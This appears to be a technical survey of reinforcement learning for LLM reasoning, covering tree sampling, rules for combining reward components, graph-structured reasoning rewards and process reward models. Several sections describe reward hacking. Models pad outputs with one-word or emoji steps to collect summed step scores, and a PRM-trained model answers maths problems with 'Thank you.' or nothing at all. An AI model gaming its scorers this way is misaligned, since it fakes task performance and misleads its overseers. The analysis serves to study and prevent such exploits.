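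The paper's own method, DATPO, therefore gives harder problems larger trees. The model first writes a few complete answers, and V is the share that are correct. The number of forks in each answer and the number of new endings per fork are both proportional to 1 − V, rounded up. If the maximums were four forks per answer and four new endings per fork, a problem with V = 0.75 would get one fork per answer with one new ending, and a problem with V = 0 would get four forks per answer with four new endings each. If all the initial answers are correct, the problem gets no forks. DATPO also adds a bonus for steps that differ in meaning from their siblings, but only if the step has a positive advantage, and the bonus shrinks during training.

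The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems, with k = 8 for MATH-500 and k = 64 for the others.

| Training | Qwen2.5 3B, average accuracy | Qwen2.5 3B, pass@k | Qwen3 4B, average accuracy | Qwen3 4B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 37.3 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| GRPO | 20.7 | 48.2 | 30.1 | 58.3 |
| TreeRL | 21.7 | 46.1 | 30.3 | 56.7 |
| DATPO | 22.4 | 54.9 | 31.3 | 60.4 |

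Pass@k rose above its starting level after GRPO, so the training did not narrow these models in absolute terms. But the untrained models were very weak, and some of the rise may come from learning to present an answer properly. Narrowing might also appear only at larger values of k.

Tree sampling alone did not preserve variety. TreeRL had slightly better average accuracy than GRPO for both models but a lower pass@k. DATPO had the best pass@k, 6.7 points above GRPO for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. The comparisons are between complete methods, so they don't separate the effect of adaptive trees from that of the bonus for variety.

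The position of the forks may explain some of TreeRL's weakness. Yu and colleagues found that the least certain tokens often cluster in a short stretch of text, so several forks explore the same decision. Hou's team found forks spread evenly over answers, but they combined many answers, so forks could still cluster within each one. With a fixed sampling budget, forking at the least certain tokens led to a correct answer on 12.0% of problems, compared with 13.3% for evenly spaced forks. Choosing whole sentences by their average uncertainty raised the share to 17.3%. *SIPO* (2026) describes another remedy, used for search agents, that lowers the priority of a fork point with each branch that already starts there.

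Results from other tree methods are mixed. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics experiment, four lines with four endings each reached a pass@32 of 27.6% on AIME problems, compared with 21.7% for sixteen separate lines. On a programming test, the difference was only 0.6 points. Cao and colleagues report that the entropy of an 8-billion-parameter base model fell faster with TreeAdv than with GRPO. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

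Entropy is easier to track during training than pass@k but is a poor substitute for it. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) found that allowing fewer forks per step lowered the entropy of a search agent, and took this as a sign that sustained exploration helps. In *TreePO*, giving more branches to unlikely continuations raised entropy, but it also produced longer answers and the lowest accuracy of the settings tested. Many of the added branches were bad reasoning, which increases variety without solving more problems.

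## Building a reward from several components

A correctness reward doesn't measure how a model reached its answer, so many researchers add other reward components, such as a score for valid structure or for brevity. They then need an aggregation rule to combine the components into one number, and a poor rule can undo the benefit of good components.

### What the extra components measure

Structure components check whether a program can read the output. Some require only a block of reasoning followed by an answer, while others require every step to name the steps it depends on. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) trains models on questions about images and requires numbered steps that each end in a boxed result. It uses this format so that a program can find the intermediate results and compare them with a reference, and doesn't treat the format as a sign of good reasoning.

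Step components score the reasoning itself, either by comparing intermediate results with a reference solution or by having a second model judge their quality. *ReCode* (2025), which trains models to write programs, uses such a score to distinguish between correct answers. The model can therefore learn from differences in reasoning quality even when every program in a GRPO group passes its tests.

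Length components discourage long traces. A model could earn a length reward by writing short wrong answers, so *Think Right* (2025) gives the reward only to correct answers and adjusts it to the difficulty of the task.

Agreement components check whether the reported answer matches the result of the reasoning. They catch a trace in which the reasoning reaches 12 but the reported answer is 15. They can't show that the written reasoning produced the answer, because a model could settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to fit it.

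### Four aggregation rules

Suppose a model gives three answers to the same problem. The first is right but long, and matches 60% of the steps in a reference solution. The second is a lucky guess that matches 10%. The third matches 90% of the steps but makes a mistake at the end. Four common rules score them as follows:

| Answer | Tokens | Weighted sum | Minimum | Gating | Constraint with a penalty |
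|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 60% of steps | 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Lucky guess, 10% of steps | 400 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, 90% of steps | 1,500 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weighted sum multiplies each component by a fixed weight and adds the results. The table uses 0.25 for correctness and 0.75 for steps, so the wrong answer scores 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.68, twice as much as the lucky guess and almost as much as the careful solution. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which studies rewards built from checklists, attributes this problem to compensation, where an answer that fails a critical criterion can recover the lost points by meeting easier ones.

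If every component runs from 0 to 1, a right answer always outscores a wrong one only if correctness has more weight than all the other components combined. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives half the weight to correctness and half to auxiliary scores for length and signs of step-by-step reasoning, so a wrong answer with perfect auxiliary scores ties with a right answer that scores zero on them.

The minimum rule sets the reward to the lowest component score, so a high score on one component cannot make up for a low score on another. But improving any component other than the lowest does not raise the reward. The rule can also combine the scores of steps within a trace. *Stop Summation* (2025) credits each step with the lowest score among that step and all later ones, whereas the usual method adds those scores up. Summing gives ten mediocre steps worth 0.5 each a total of 5, but three good steps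 worth 0.9 each only 2.7. In one training run with sums, the model learned to write only thinking steps and never solved the problem.

Gating adds the secondary components to the reward only when the main one is satisfied. In the table, the right answers keep their weighted sums and the wrong answer gets zero. Multiplying the components by correctness has the same effect when correctness is either 0 or 1, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows. If the main score can fall in between, a gate needs a threshold. In the paper's experiments with such scores, gates at several thresholds did worse than multiplication and made the answers too short.

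A constraint sets a limit that the model should respect on average, and a penalty enforces it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, limit the average length to a budget of B tokens. An answer with correctness c and length L gets the reward

$$c - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L - B}{B},\ 0\right)$$

The table uses B = 2,000 and λ = 0.5, so the long answer loses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The lucky guess scores highest because this reward does not score the steps. During training, the program raises λ when the average length is over budget and lowers it when under, so the researchers choose a length limit instead of guessing the right penalty. *Leash* (2025) uses the same kind of constraint.

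LACONIC also caps λ, because a very large penalty would make a short wrong answer score higher than a long right one. If the longest possible answer has 4,000 tokens and the budget is 2,000, the cap is 2,000 / (4,000 − 2,000) = 1. An earlier version of the penalty also rewarded answers for being shorter than the budget, which drove the model towards extremely short answers. With the final version, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52% fewer tokens on four mathematics tests, and its average accuracy fell from 51.1% to 50.3%.

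### Evidence for gating

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, tested gating on mathematics problems with three linked parts, the last of which is usually a proof. A language model judges whether the proof is right and rates the reasoning from 1 to 5. With gating, a wrong proof gets 0 and a right one gets

$$0.6 + 0.4 \min(1,\ p/4)$$

where p is the rating. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 45.7% with this reward, 41.3% with a softer gate that gave wrong proofs some credit, and 39.1% with a plain weighted sum. The data set has 151 problems, of which 105 were for training, so these scores correspond to 21, 19 and 18 of the remaining 46. A lead of three problems is weak evidence.

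The ratings are stronger evidence for the gate. Without it, 34% of the wrong proofs got a rating of 3 or more, so a weighted sum would have rewarded many of them for sounding convincing. But a gate is only as reliable as its test of correctness, which here was also a language model's judgement.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, reports that an agent exploited a weighted sum of correctness and behaviour scores until its trainers added a correctness gate, which counts behaviour scores only for answers that pass. It recommends gating over tuning the weights further. It also warns that a gate prevents learning when almost every answer fails, because almost every reward is then zero. In such cases, it suggests fine-tuning first, or starting with easier problems, or giving partial credit for correctness.

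### Structural Chain-of-Thought

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin et al., 2026) trains models to write their reasoning as a graph that a program can execute. In one example, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. A graph for this problem can have two constants, 48 and 2, and two operations, 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. The program calculates each node from its inputs and takes the last node's value, 72, as the answer.

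These graphs show which results each calculation uses. Unlike a search tree, they contain no rejected alternatives or backtracking. The method therefore tests whether rewards can teach structured reasoning, but not whether they can teach search.

GPT-4o wrote the reference graphs for the three arithmetic data sets, and a program checked that each produced the right answer. For the two sets of logical proofs, Senatorov and colleagues rebuilt the graphs from existing solutions. They fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on half of the training problems, then used the other half for GRPO with 16 graphs per problem.

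The total reward is a plain sum of the components below, with no gate:

| Component | Used for | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | All tasks | 2 if valid, −2 if not |
| Correctness | Arithmetic | 3 if exact, 1 if within 10%, 0.5 if within 20%, −0.5 if further off, −1.5 if the graph can't run, −2 if there is no valid graph |
| Overlap | Arithmetic | 1 for each constant or operation whose value matches the reference, −1.5 for an empty graph, −2 for an invalid one |
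| Facts used | Proofs | 2 × F1 − 1 |
| Proof steps | Proofs | 3 × F1 − 1.5 |
| Stated answer | Answer-graph tests | 3 if right, −0.5 if wrong, −2 if missing |
| Agreement | Answer-graph tests | 3 if the stated answer equals the graph's result, −0.5 if it differs, −1.5 if the graph can't run, −2 if either is missing |

F1 measures how well two sets match, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two components apply only in separate experiments where the model also states an answer after the graph.

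### Results on five data sets

The table gives the four models' average scores in percent. "Free-form" means ordinary text. The free-form GRPO runs rewarded correct answers and the right format.

| Data set | Task | Graph SFT | Graph SFT and GRPO | Free-form SFT | Free-form GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k+ | School word problems with altered arithmetic | 33 | 35 | 24 | 8 |
| iGSM | Computer-generated problems with many quantities | 47 | 59 | 49 | 32 |
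| MATH | Competition mathematics | 14 | 19 | 40 | 61 |
| Entailment | Science proofs from given facts | 9 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| ProofWriter | Logical proofs from facts and rules | 48 | 61 | 48 | 10 |

GRPO with the graph reward beat graph SFT alone on every data set, by 2 to 13 points. Each GRPO run took about 2.5 hours, compared with 20 minutes for SFT, so part of the gain may come from more training. The graphs are usually shorter than free-form reasoning. On iGSM, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote an average of 233 tokens with graphs and 1,423 with free-form GRPO.

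The graph models' lead over free-form GRPO is less impressive than it looks. On the two proof sets, a proof counts as correct only if its facts and steps exactly match the reference. The graph models trained on such proofs, while free-form GRPO did not reward them. Each GSM8k+ problem redefines the signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The program that executes a graph can apply these definitions, but a free-form model has to do the unfamiliar arithmetic itself.

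The graph model failed most clearly on MATH, where it averaged 19% and free-form GRPO averaged 61%. For Qwen3, the scores were 30% and 85%. Senatorov and colleagues partly blame memorization. They used a test that counts a problem as memorized if showing the model other problems from the same data set makes the problem's text less predictable to the model. By this measure, the four models had memorized 26% to 71% of MATH, while a reference model whose training text predates the data set scored about 15%. Memorization scores for iGSM were close to zero. A model may be able to recall a familiar solution in words but not as a graph.

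The graph format is probably also too narrow for MATH. It allows only addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers and remainders. Much of competition mathematics consists of finding the right equation or counting argument, which the model has to do internally before it can write the graph. Fine-tuning on answers alone reached 26%, higher than either graph method. Memorization could have helped there too, but the result suggests that writing the graph can hinder the model.

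### What the graph reward favours

The scores below come from applying the reward formula to a hypothetical example, not from trained models. Suppose a reference graph has four constants and four operations, all with different values. A model's graph copies everything except the last operation, whose value is off by less than 10%. Seven nodes match, so the graph scores 7 for overlap, plus 2 for structure and 1 for being close, for a total of 10.

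Another graph reaches the right answer through different steps. It matches only three of the constants and the final value, for example because it multiplies by 0.5 instead of dividing by 2. It scores 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, which is lower than the wrong graph's score. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, the wrong graph would get an advantage of +1 and the right one −1, so training would make the wrong graph more likely.

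A correct graph that follows the reference exactly would score 2 + 3 + 8 = 13, so the reward still favours correct answers along the expected route. But the imbalance grows with the size of the problem, because a correct answer earns at most 3 points, while a reference with 18 operations, the most in iGSM, offers up to 18 points for the operations alone.

A model can also raise the overlap score by padding, because an extra node can add a match but can't lower the score. Repeating a number doesn't help, since the score compares sets of distinct values. But a model could list every whole number from 1 to 100 as a constant and match all the reference constants in that range. It could also add speculative calculations, as long as the last node still held its answer.

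F1, which the reward uses for proofs, discourages this. If a graph has g nodes, the reference has r, and m of them match, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g + r}$$

Extra nodes increase g, so they lower the score unless enough of them match. The StructReward step score is simpler still, with the number of matches divided by the number of generated steps, m/g. The three measures treat the same changes differently when the reference has eight nodes:

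| Graph | Number of matches | m/g | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 nodes, 7 match | 7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 8 more nodes added, 1 of which matches | 8 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Final result only | 1 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Padding raises the count but lowers the other two scores. A solution that leaves out the steps and gives only the correct final result gets full marks on m/g. StructReward gives its step score only when the answer is right, but a model can still skip the reasoning. F1 penalizes both padding and omission.

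Using F1 would also rank the two graphs in the earlier example correctly. If the overlap score were 3 × F1 − 1.5, as it is for proof steps, the wrong graph would score 2 + 1 + 1.125 = 4.125. The correct graph, with four of its eight nodes matching, would score 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. The correct graph would still lose points for taking another valid route. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own reward. Gating would remove the overlap points from wrong graphs.

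The experiments show no clear sign of large-scale padding. GRPO often made the graphs shorter, for example reducing the Falcon 3 model's average output on iGSM from 788 to 251 tokens. Graphs with unused nodes accounted for 9% to 20% of failures on GSM8k+ and up to 36% on iGSM, but the paper gives no comparable figures for the models before GRPO. Unused nodes can also come from an unfinished attempt at a solution rather than from padding.

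The overlap score didn't seem to help accuracy either. Removing it changed Qwen3's accuracy on GSM8k+ from 43.9% to 44.0%. Removing the structure or correctness score lowered accuracy to 42.5% and 42.8% respectively, but all these differences are close to the normal variation between runs. The small effect of removing correctness is less surprising because the right final value also earns an overlap point. Sampling 16 graphs and taking a majority vote raised accuracy to 47.0%, a larger gain than from any change to the reward.

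### Does the answer come from the graph?

In the answer-graph tests, the model writes a graph and then states its own answer. Senatorov and colleagues compared how often the graph's result and the stated answer were right. After GRPO, the two rates differed by 0.2 points on iGSM, 0.4 on MATH and 3.5 on ProofWriter, all smaller gaps than after SFT. The rates must be similar if the model takes its answers from the graphs, but similar rates don't prove that it does.

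A second test edits the graph, for example by replacing an operation, and asks the model for an answer again. The model passes only if its answer matches the graph both before and after the edit:

| Training | iGSM | MATH | ProofWriter | GSM8k+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph SFT | 44.0% | 21.4% | 49.4% | 0% |
| Graph SFT and GRPO | 48.2% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 0% |

The near doubling on MATH is weaker evidence than it looks that GRPO made the models rely more on their graphs, because the reward in this experiment gave 3 points whenever the stated answer agreed with the graph. For the Llama 3.2 model on MATH, agreement with its own graph rose from 35% to 88%, while the share of answers that followed an edited graph rose only from 45% to 47%. Most of the improvement was therefore in agreement, which was rewarded directly.

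On GSM8k+, the two answers almost never agreed. Qwen3's graphs gave the right result for 44.3% of the problems, but its stated answers were right for only 0.2%. In 42.0% of cases, the stated answer matched the answer to the original problem, before the arithmetic changed. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling memorized answers. It could also have been calculating the graph's result with ordinary arithmetic, which would produce a similar pattern.

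The reward strongly encouraged agreement on these problems. A correct graph with a matching answer earned 6 points from the last two components, while the same graph with an ordinary arithmetic answer lost 1 point. But GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some of the samples. If none of the 16 answers to a problem used the new definitions, GRPO could not reinforce their use on that problem.

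### Matching a teacher's reasoning

*RLKD* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned component to compare a model's reasoning with that of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. A 7-billion-parameter model first breaks both reasoning traces into steps, each with a plan, a smaller question and its answer. A second model of the same size then compares each step with the DeepSeek-R1 step in the same position.

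A step whose plan matches earns 1 point if its question and answer also match, 0.5 if one of them differs, and 0.25 if both do. Scoring stops at the first plan that doesn't match. If the first two steps match completely, the third differs only in its answer, and the fourth has a different plan, the total is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5.

Stopping early removes the incentive to pad the end of a trace, but it makes the reward very sensitive to order. A correct solution that begins with a different plan gets zero for structure, even if all its later steps match. One extra step at the start can have the same effect, because every later step is then compared with the wrong part of the teacher's trace. The monotonic matching in StructReward avoids this by letting a step match a later one in the reference.

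Xu and colleagues weight correctness and structure equally and give two format scores smaller weights. But as the algorithm is written, the structure score can rise by one point for every step, while the correctness score is at most one. Unless the training program rescales the total, a response that follows the teacher for three steps and gets the wrong answer scores higher than one that reaches the correct answer by another route.

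They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, using 3,200 problems. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the first three columns give average accuracy over repeated attempts:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | AIME 2024, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 50.2 | 93.2 | 83.3 |
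| GRPO | 52.3 | 49.8 | 93.7 | 83.3 |
| RLKD | 53.6 | 52.8 | 95.1 | 86.7 |

Average accuracy is 1.3 to 3.0 points higher than with GRPO, and the higher pass@64 amounts to solving one more AIME problem. Xu and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose the balance between correctness and structure, which may have raised those scores slightly.

The paper argues that every step in a trace is a choice among several possible smaller questions, so matching the teacher's choices teaches the model the tree of options behind the teacher's reasoning. But the reward is based on only one path from the teacher and gives no credit for the others. Better evidence comes from a test in which the model answered each question 16 times. Its steps became more varied during training, moving closer to the teacher's level of variety. This suggests the reward did not simply make the model repeat fixed solutions, though it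 doesn't show that the model had learned which branches were worth exploring.

### Scoring a graph by its shape

Liu, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Reasoning Paradigm*, avoid the need for a reference solution by scoring only the shape of the reasoning. Each node contains a piece of text and a list of the earlier nodes it depends on. A label gives its purpose, such as stating known facts, combining results or reflecting on an earlier step. The graph reward is a weighted sum of five scores:

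- whether the labels and links follow the format, such as known facts having no earlier nodes
- one divided by the number of disconnected parts
- the share of the text that lies on a path from the start to the answer
- whether any such path exists
- the share of nodes that lead to the answer

These scores are quick to calculate and allow any valid route, but they don't account for the text in the nodes, so a model can earn full marks for linking nonsense to the answer. The scores also change with how the model records backtracking, even when it tries the same moves. The earlier Game of 24 tree has six nodes, including two dead ends, so only 4/6 = 67% of its nodes lead to the answer. If the model adds a reflection after each dead end and links the next good step to it, every node leads to the answer and the score rises to 100%.

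Liu, Ou and colleagues therefore limit what the graph scores can do. Their method, stratified clipping, compares the graph scores of right answers only with those of other right answers, and likewise for wrong answers. If q is an answer's graph score, the advantages are

$$A_{\text{right}} = 1 - \bar{c} + \max(0,\ q - \bar{q}_{\text{right}}), \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\bar{c} + \min(0,\ q - \bar{q}_{\text{wrong}})$$

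where c̄ is the share of right answers in the group, and the two averages of q cover right and wrong answers separately. Suppose a group has two right and two wrong answers, and each pair has graph scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The right answers get advantages of 0.7 and 0.5, and the wrong ones get −0.5 and −0.7. A good graph can earn a right answer a bonus, but it can't give a wrong answer a positive advantage. Unlike a simple gate, this rule still teaches the model about structure when every answer is wrong, by penalizing the answers with below-average graphs.

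Tests with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model show how much the aggregation rule can matter:

| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph SFT | 81.6 | 75.0 | 40.0 |
| Graph SFT, then ordinary GRPO | 88.8 | 79.9 | 43.8 |
| With graph rewards, without stratified clipping | 84.2 | 76.2 | 32.5 |
| With graph rewards and stratified clipping | 91.2 | 82.5 | 46.7 |

Without stratified clipping, the graph rewards led to lower scores than ordinary GRPO on all three tests and left the AIME score 7.5 points below its level before reinforcement learning. With stratified clipping, they led to scores 2.5 to 2.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO. The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

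The graph rewards also shortened the traces. Adding the scores for disconnected parts and useful text reduced the model's average output on AIME problems from 22,500 tokens to 7,040 and raised the share it solved from 43.3% to 46.7%. The shorter traces may contain less repetition or fewer failed attempts, but the paper does not measure how often the model backtracked.

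## Learned scorers of steps and qualities, and how models exploit them

Most of the reward components described so far come from a fixed formula or a comparison with a reference solution. But many questions have no reference solution, and a sound step can differ from the reference. Researchers therefore train a second model to score steps or whole answers. These learned scorers can help pick the best of a few answers, but they are less reliable as training rewards, because training changes the policy in whatever way raises the score, including by exploiting the scorer's mistakes.

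### Training a process reward model

A process reward model (PRM) reads a question and a partial solution and scores the latest step, usually between 0 and 1. Some PRMs learn from people's judgements of individual steps, but completions sampled from a model (rollouts) are a cheaper source of labels. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model write 16 answers to each mathematics question, and kept the questions with both right and wrong answers. The model then wrote eight completions from the end of every step. A step was labelled 1 if at least one completion reached the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

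If y is the label and f is the PRM's score, the loss for one step is

$$-\,y \log f - (1-y)\log(1-f)$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the label is 1, and 2.30 if it is 0.

As in *ReST-MCTS*, these labels can be wrong in both directions. For example, a wrong step from which the model recovers 5% of the time still has a 34% chance of getting the label 1.

PRMs also differ in what their scores measure. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, the chance that it leads to the right answer. In the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic but leads to a dead end, so its correctness is 1 and its value is 0. A PRM trained on correctness would give the step a high score, so it is a poor guide to which branch a search should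 abandon.

The labels take less compute to produce in a tree, because solutions with the same beginning can share them. One method in the survey, OmegaPRM, keeps its rollouts in an MCTS tree and uses binary search to find the first error in a solution. For a wrong solution with 16 steps, the search takes four tests instead of up to 16.

A trained PRM can score steps without new rollouts, but it was trained on solutions from a particular version of a model. During reinforcement learning, the policy's solutions move away from those, so the PRM has to score text unlike its training data.

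### Separate scores for separate qualities

A multi-objective reward model gives an answer a separate score for each of several qualities, such as correctness, coherence or verbosity. It learns from answers that people or other models have rated on those qualities. HelpSteer2, a dataset from 2024, contains about 20,000 examples with human ratings. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the same year, learned its separate scores from about 585,000 examples and uses a small extra network to weight them.

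Ratings of this kind are expensive, so most reward models learn only which of two answers people preferred. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained both kinds of score on one shared network. Their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big) + \lVert R(x,y) - r \rVert^2$$

The first term fits the model to human preferences. The model gives each answer a single overall score s, y_c is the answer people chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the model gives the human choice a probability of 73%. The second term is the squared difference between the predicted ratings R and the actual ratings r. The two terms can use different questions and answers.

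The idea is that a policy can't easily raise all the ratings at once with a simple trick. To test this, Zhang's team trained a 2-billion-parameter chat model against several scorers and used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. With an ordinary preference scorer, the score used in training kept rising while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell, the usual sign of reward hacking. With the jointly trained scorer, both rose throughout. The overall score s worked about as well alone as when averaged with the ratings, so the ratings seem to help mainly by improving the shared network.

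Training two separate scorers and averaging them was less dependable. It helped in reinforcement learning, but it did worse than the ordinary preference scorer in best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because the separate rating model was too weak and made the average less accurate. A scorer that treated only length as a separate quality also failed, as the stand-in's score fell during reinforcement learning on questions from a new source.

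These experiments used chat data, so their relevance to reasoning is uncertain. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, the joint scorer got 62.7% with the smaller training set and an ordinary one got 58.4%, but two other modified scorers got 72.7% and 77.0%. The stand-in for human judgement is also a learned model, so the experiment would miss any exploit that works on both the stand-in and the scorer being tested. When the scorers had 7 billion parameters and the questions came from a new source, there was no clear sign of hacking even with the ordinary scorer.

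### Step scores as a guide to search

A PRM can also steer a tree search at answer time, by choosing which partial solutions to continue. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared this kind of search with best-of-N on 23 sets of mathematics problems. They used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model as the policy, with the PRM made for it. For best-of-N, they sampled eight complete solutions from the policy and used the PRM's step scores to choose one.

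| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Best-of-8, by the lowest step score | 72.2 |
| Best-of-8, by the sum of step scores | 67.6 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4 |
| Beam search (keeps the 4 best partial solutions) | 71.9 |
| MCTS | 71.2 |
| Greedy search (takes the best of 20 next steps) | 71.2 |
| Best-first search (continues the highest score anywhere) | 46.0 |
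| At least one of 8 solutions right | 79.8 |

No search method beat the best version of best-of-8, although the searches generated considerably more tokens. Beam search and MCTS did slightly worse, but the differences were not statistically significant, while greedy search did significantly worse. Best-first search did badly partly because it stops at the first finished solution and has no others to compare it with.

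Searching more widely for high-scoring steps didn't improve accuracy. Raising the number of candidates in greedy search from 6 to 20 lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 71.2%. Cinquin and colleagues also designed a method that keeps sampling next steps until another sample is unlikely to be worth the extra compute, but its two versions reached only 70.5% and 71.4%. The PRM's choices also limited accuracy. At least one of the policy's eight solutions was right on 79.8% of the problems, so on about 7% of the problems the PRM picked a wrong answer when a right one was available.

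Cinquin and colleagues blame the scores of early steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since even a perfect estimate of an early step's value can't predict mistakes the model has yet to make. But a search has to rely on these early scores, while best-of-N can use the last score alone. MCTS, which did relatively well among the searches, used only the PRM's scores for finished solutions. The scores were also less accurate on problems unlike the PRM's training data.

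The study covers only one policy and one PRM, but it suggests that tree search adds little at answer time when only a PRM of this quality guides it. This is compatible with rStar-Math's finding that search can produce better training data than sampling, because in rStar-Math a verifier with the known answers could correct the scorer.

Choosing among only eight samples gives a scorer's errors little chance to affect the result. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested up to 512 samples, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a general reward model that scores whole answers. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. As the number of samples grew, the highest-scoring answer was more often an unusual one that the reward model had misjudged. Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers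 kept GSM8K accuracy at 81.1% with 512 samples. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 80.3%.

### Why summing step scores pays for padding

Best-of-N can choose only among answers that the policy already writes. Reinforcement learning goes further, because it makes high-scoring answers more common and then samples again. How the program combines the step scores matters a great deal here:

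| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Ten steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four steps at 0.9, one at 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus five filler steps at 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| The same four good steps without the bad one | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores rewards extra steps. Averaging them removes that incentive when all steps score the same, but filler can still dilute the effect of a bad step, here raising the average from 0.76 to 0.83. Adding a step can never raise the minimum score, but leaving out a difficult step can, as the last row shows. Using the minimum therefore rewards answers that avoid anything the PRM might criticize.

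Gao and colleagues saw padding when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, adding the PRM's score for each step to a reward for correct answers. A correct answer earned 5 points and a step at most 1, so six filler steps scoring 0.9 each would earn more than a correct answer. The model learned to write many very short steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One sample answer earned 146.42 points, which takes more than 140 steps.

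On the MATH test, the model solved 24.9% of the problems before training and 30.6% after training on correctness alone. With the step scores added, it solved 11.2% after the first pass through the data, and later passes made it worse. Rescaling the scores to a standard range only delayed the decline, with the model solving 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

Gao and colleagues then tried two ways to limit the total reward. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets 0 and a step that scores 0.2 gets -0.6, so filler steps can't add to the total. The second, Delta, counts the last step's score as 0 and gives each earlier step its own score minus the next step's. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0. They add up to the first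 step's score, 0.9, however many steps follow it.

With both changes, the padding disappeared and the model solved 31.4% of the problems, but the step scores added less than one percentage point to the result from the correctness reward alone. With random sampling instead of the single most likely answer, the gain was slightly larger, from 27.1% to 28.2%.

### What PURE fixed and what it didn't

PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, replaces the sum with a minimum. Its PRM was trained on human step labels. When choosing among 1,024 solutions per MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. A weak scorer therefore can't explain all the problems that arose in training.

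The program gives most of the weight to the lowest-scoring step. For two steps at 0.9 and 0.2, the second gets 99.9% of the weight. Steps after the worst one receive almost no credit or blame. The experimenters trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a verifier, the PRM or both. In the combined version, only a tenth of the problems had known answers for the verifier to check. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

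| Model | Before training | Verifier only | PRM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with summed step rewards collapsed after 25 updates, and after 80 updates the average score of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had dropped to about 30. Training with the minimum step reward remained stable for more than 200 updates, and models with PRM rewards reached the accuracy of the verifier-only model in about 30% of the training steps.

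The best result, 53.3, is less reliable than it looks. Almost all of its lead over the verifier-only model comes from AMC 2023, where it solved 33 of 40 problems and the other model solved 24. On the other four tests, their averages differ by less than a point. The combined reward led for all three models, but the paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, which favours lucky results.

Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the score from a verifier not used in training dropped sharply after about 270 updates, while the PRM's score kept rising. The model had begun to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, which is an extreme case of the omissions that the minimum encourages. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it rated these openings as harmless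 first steps even though no solution followed.

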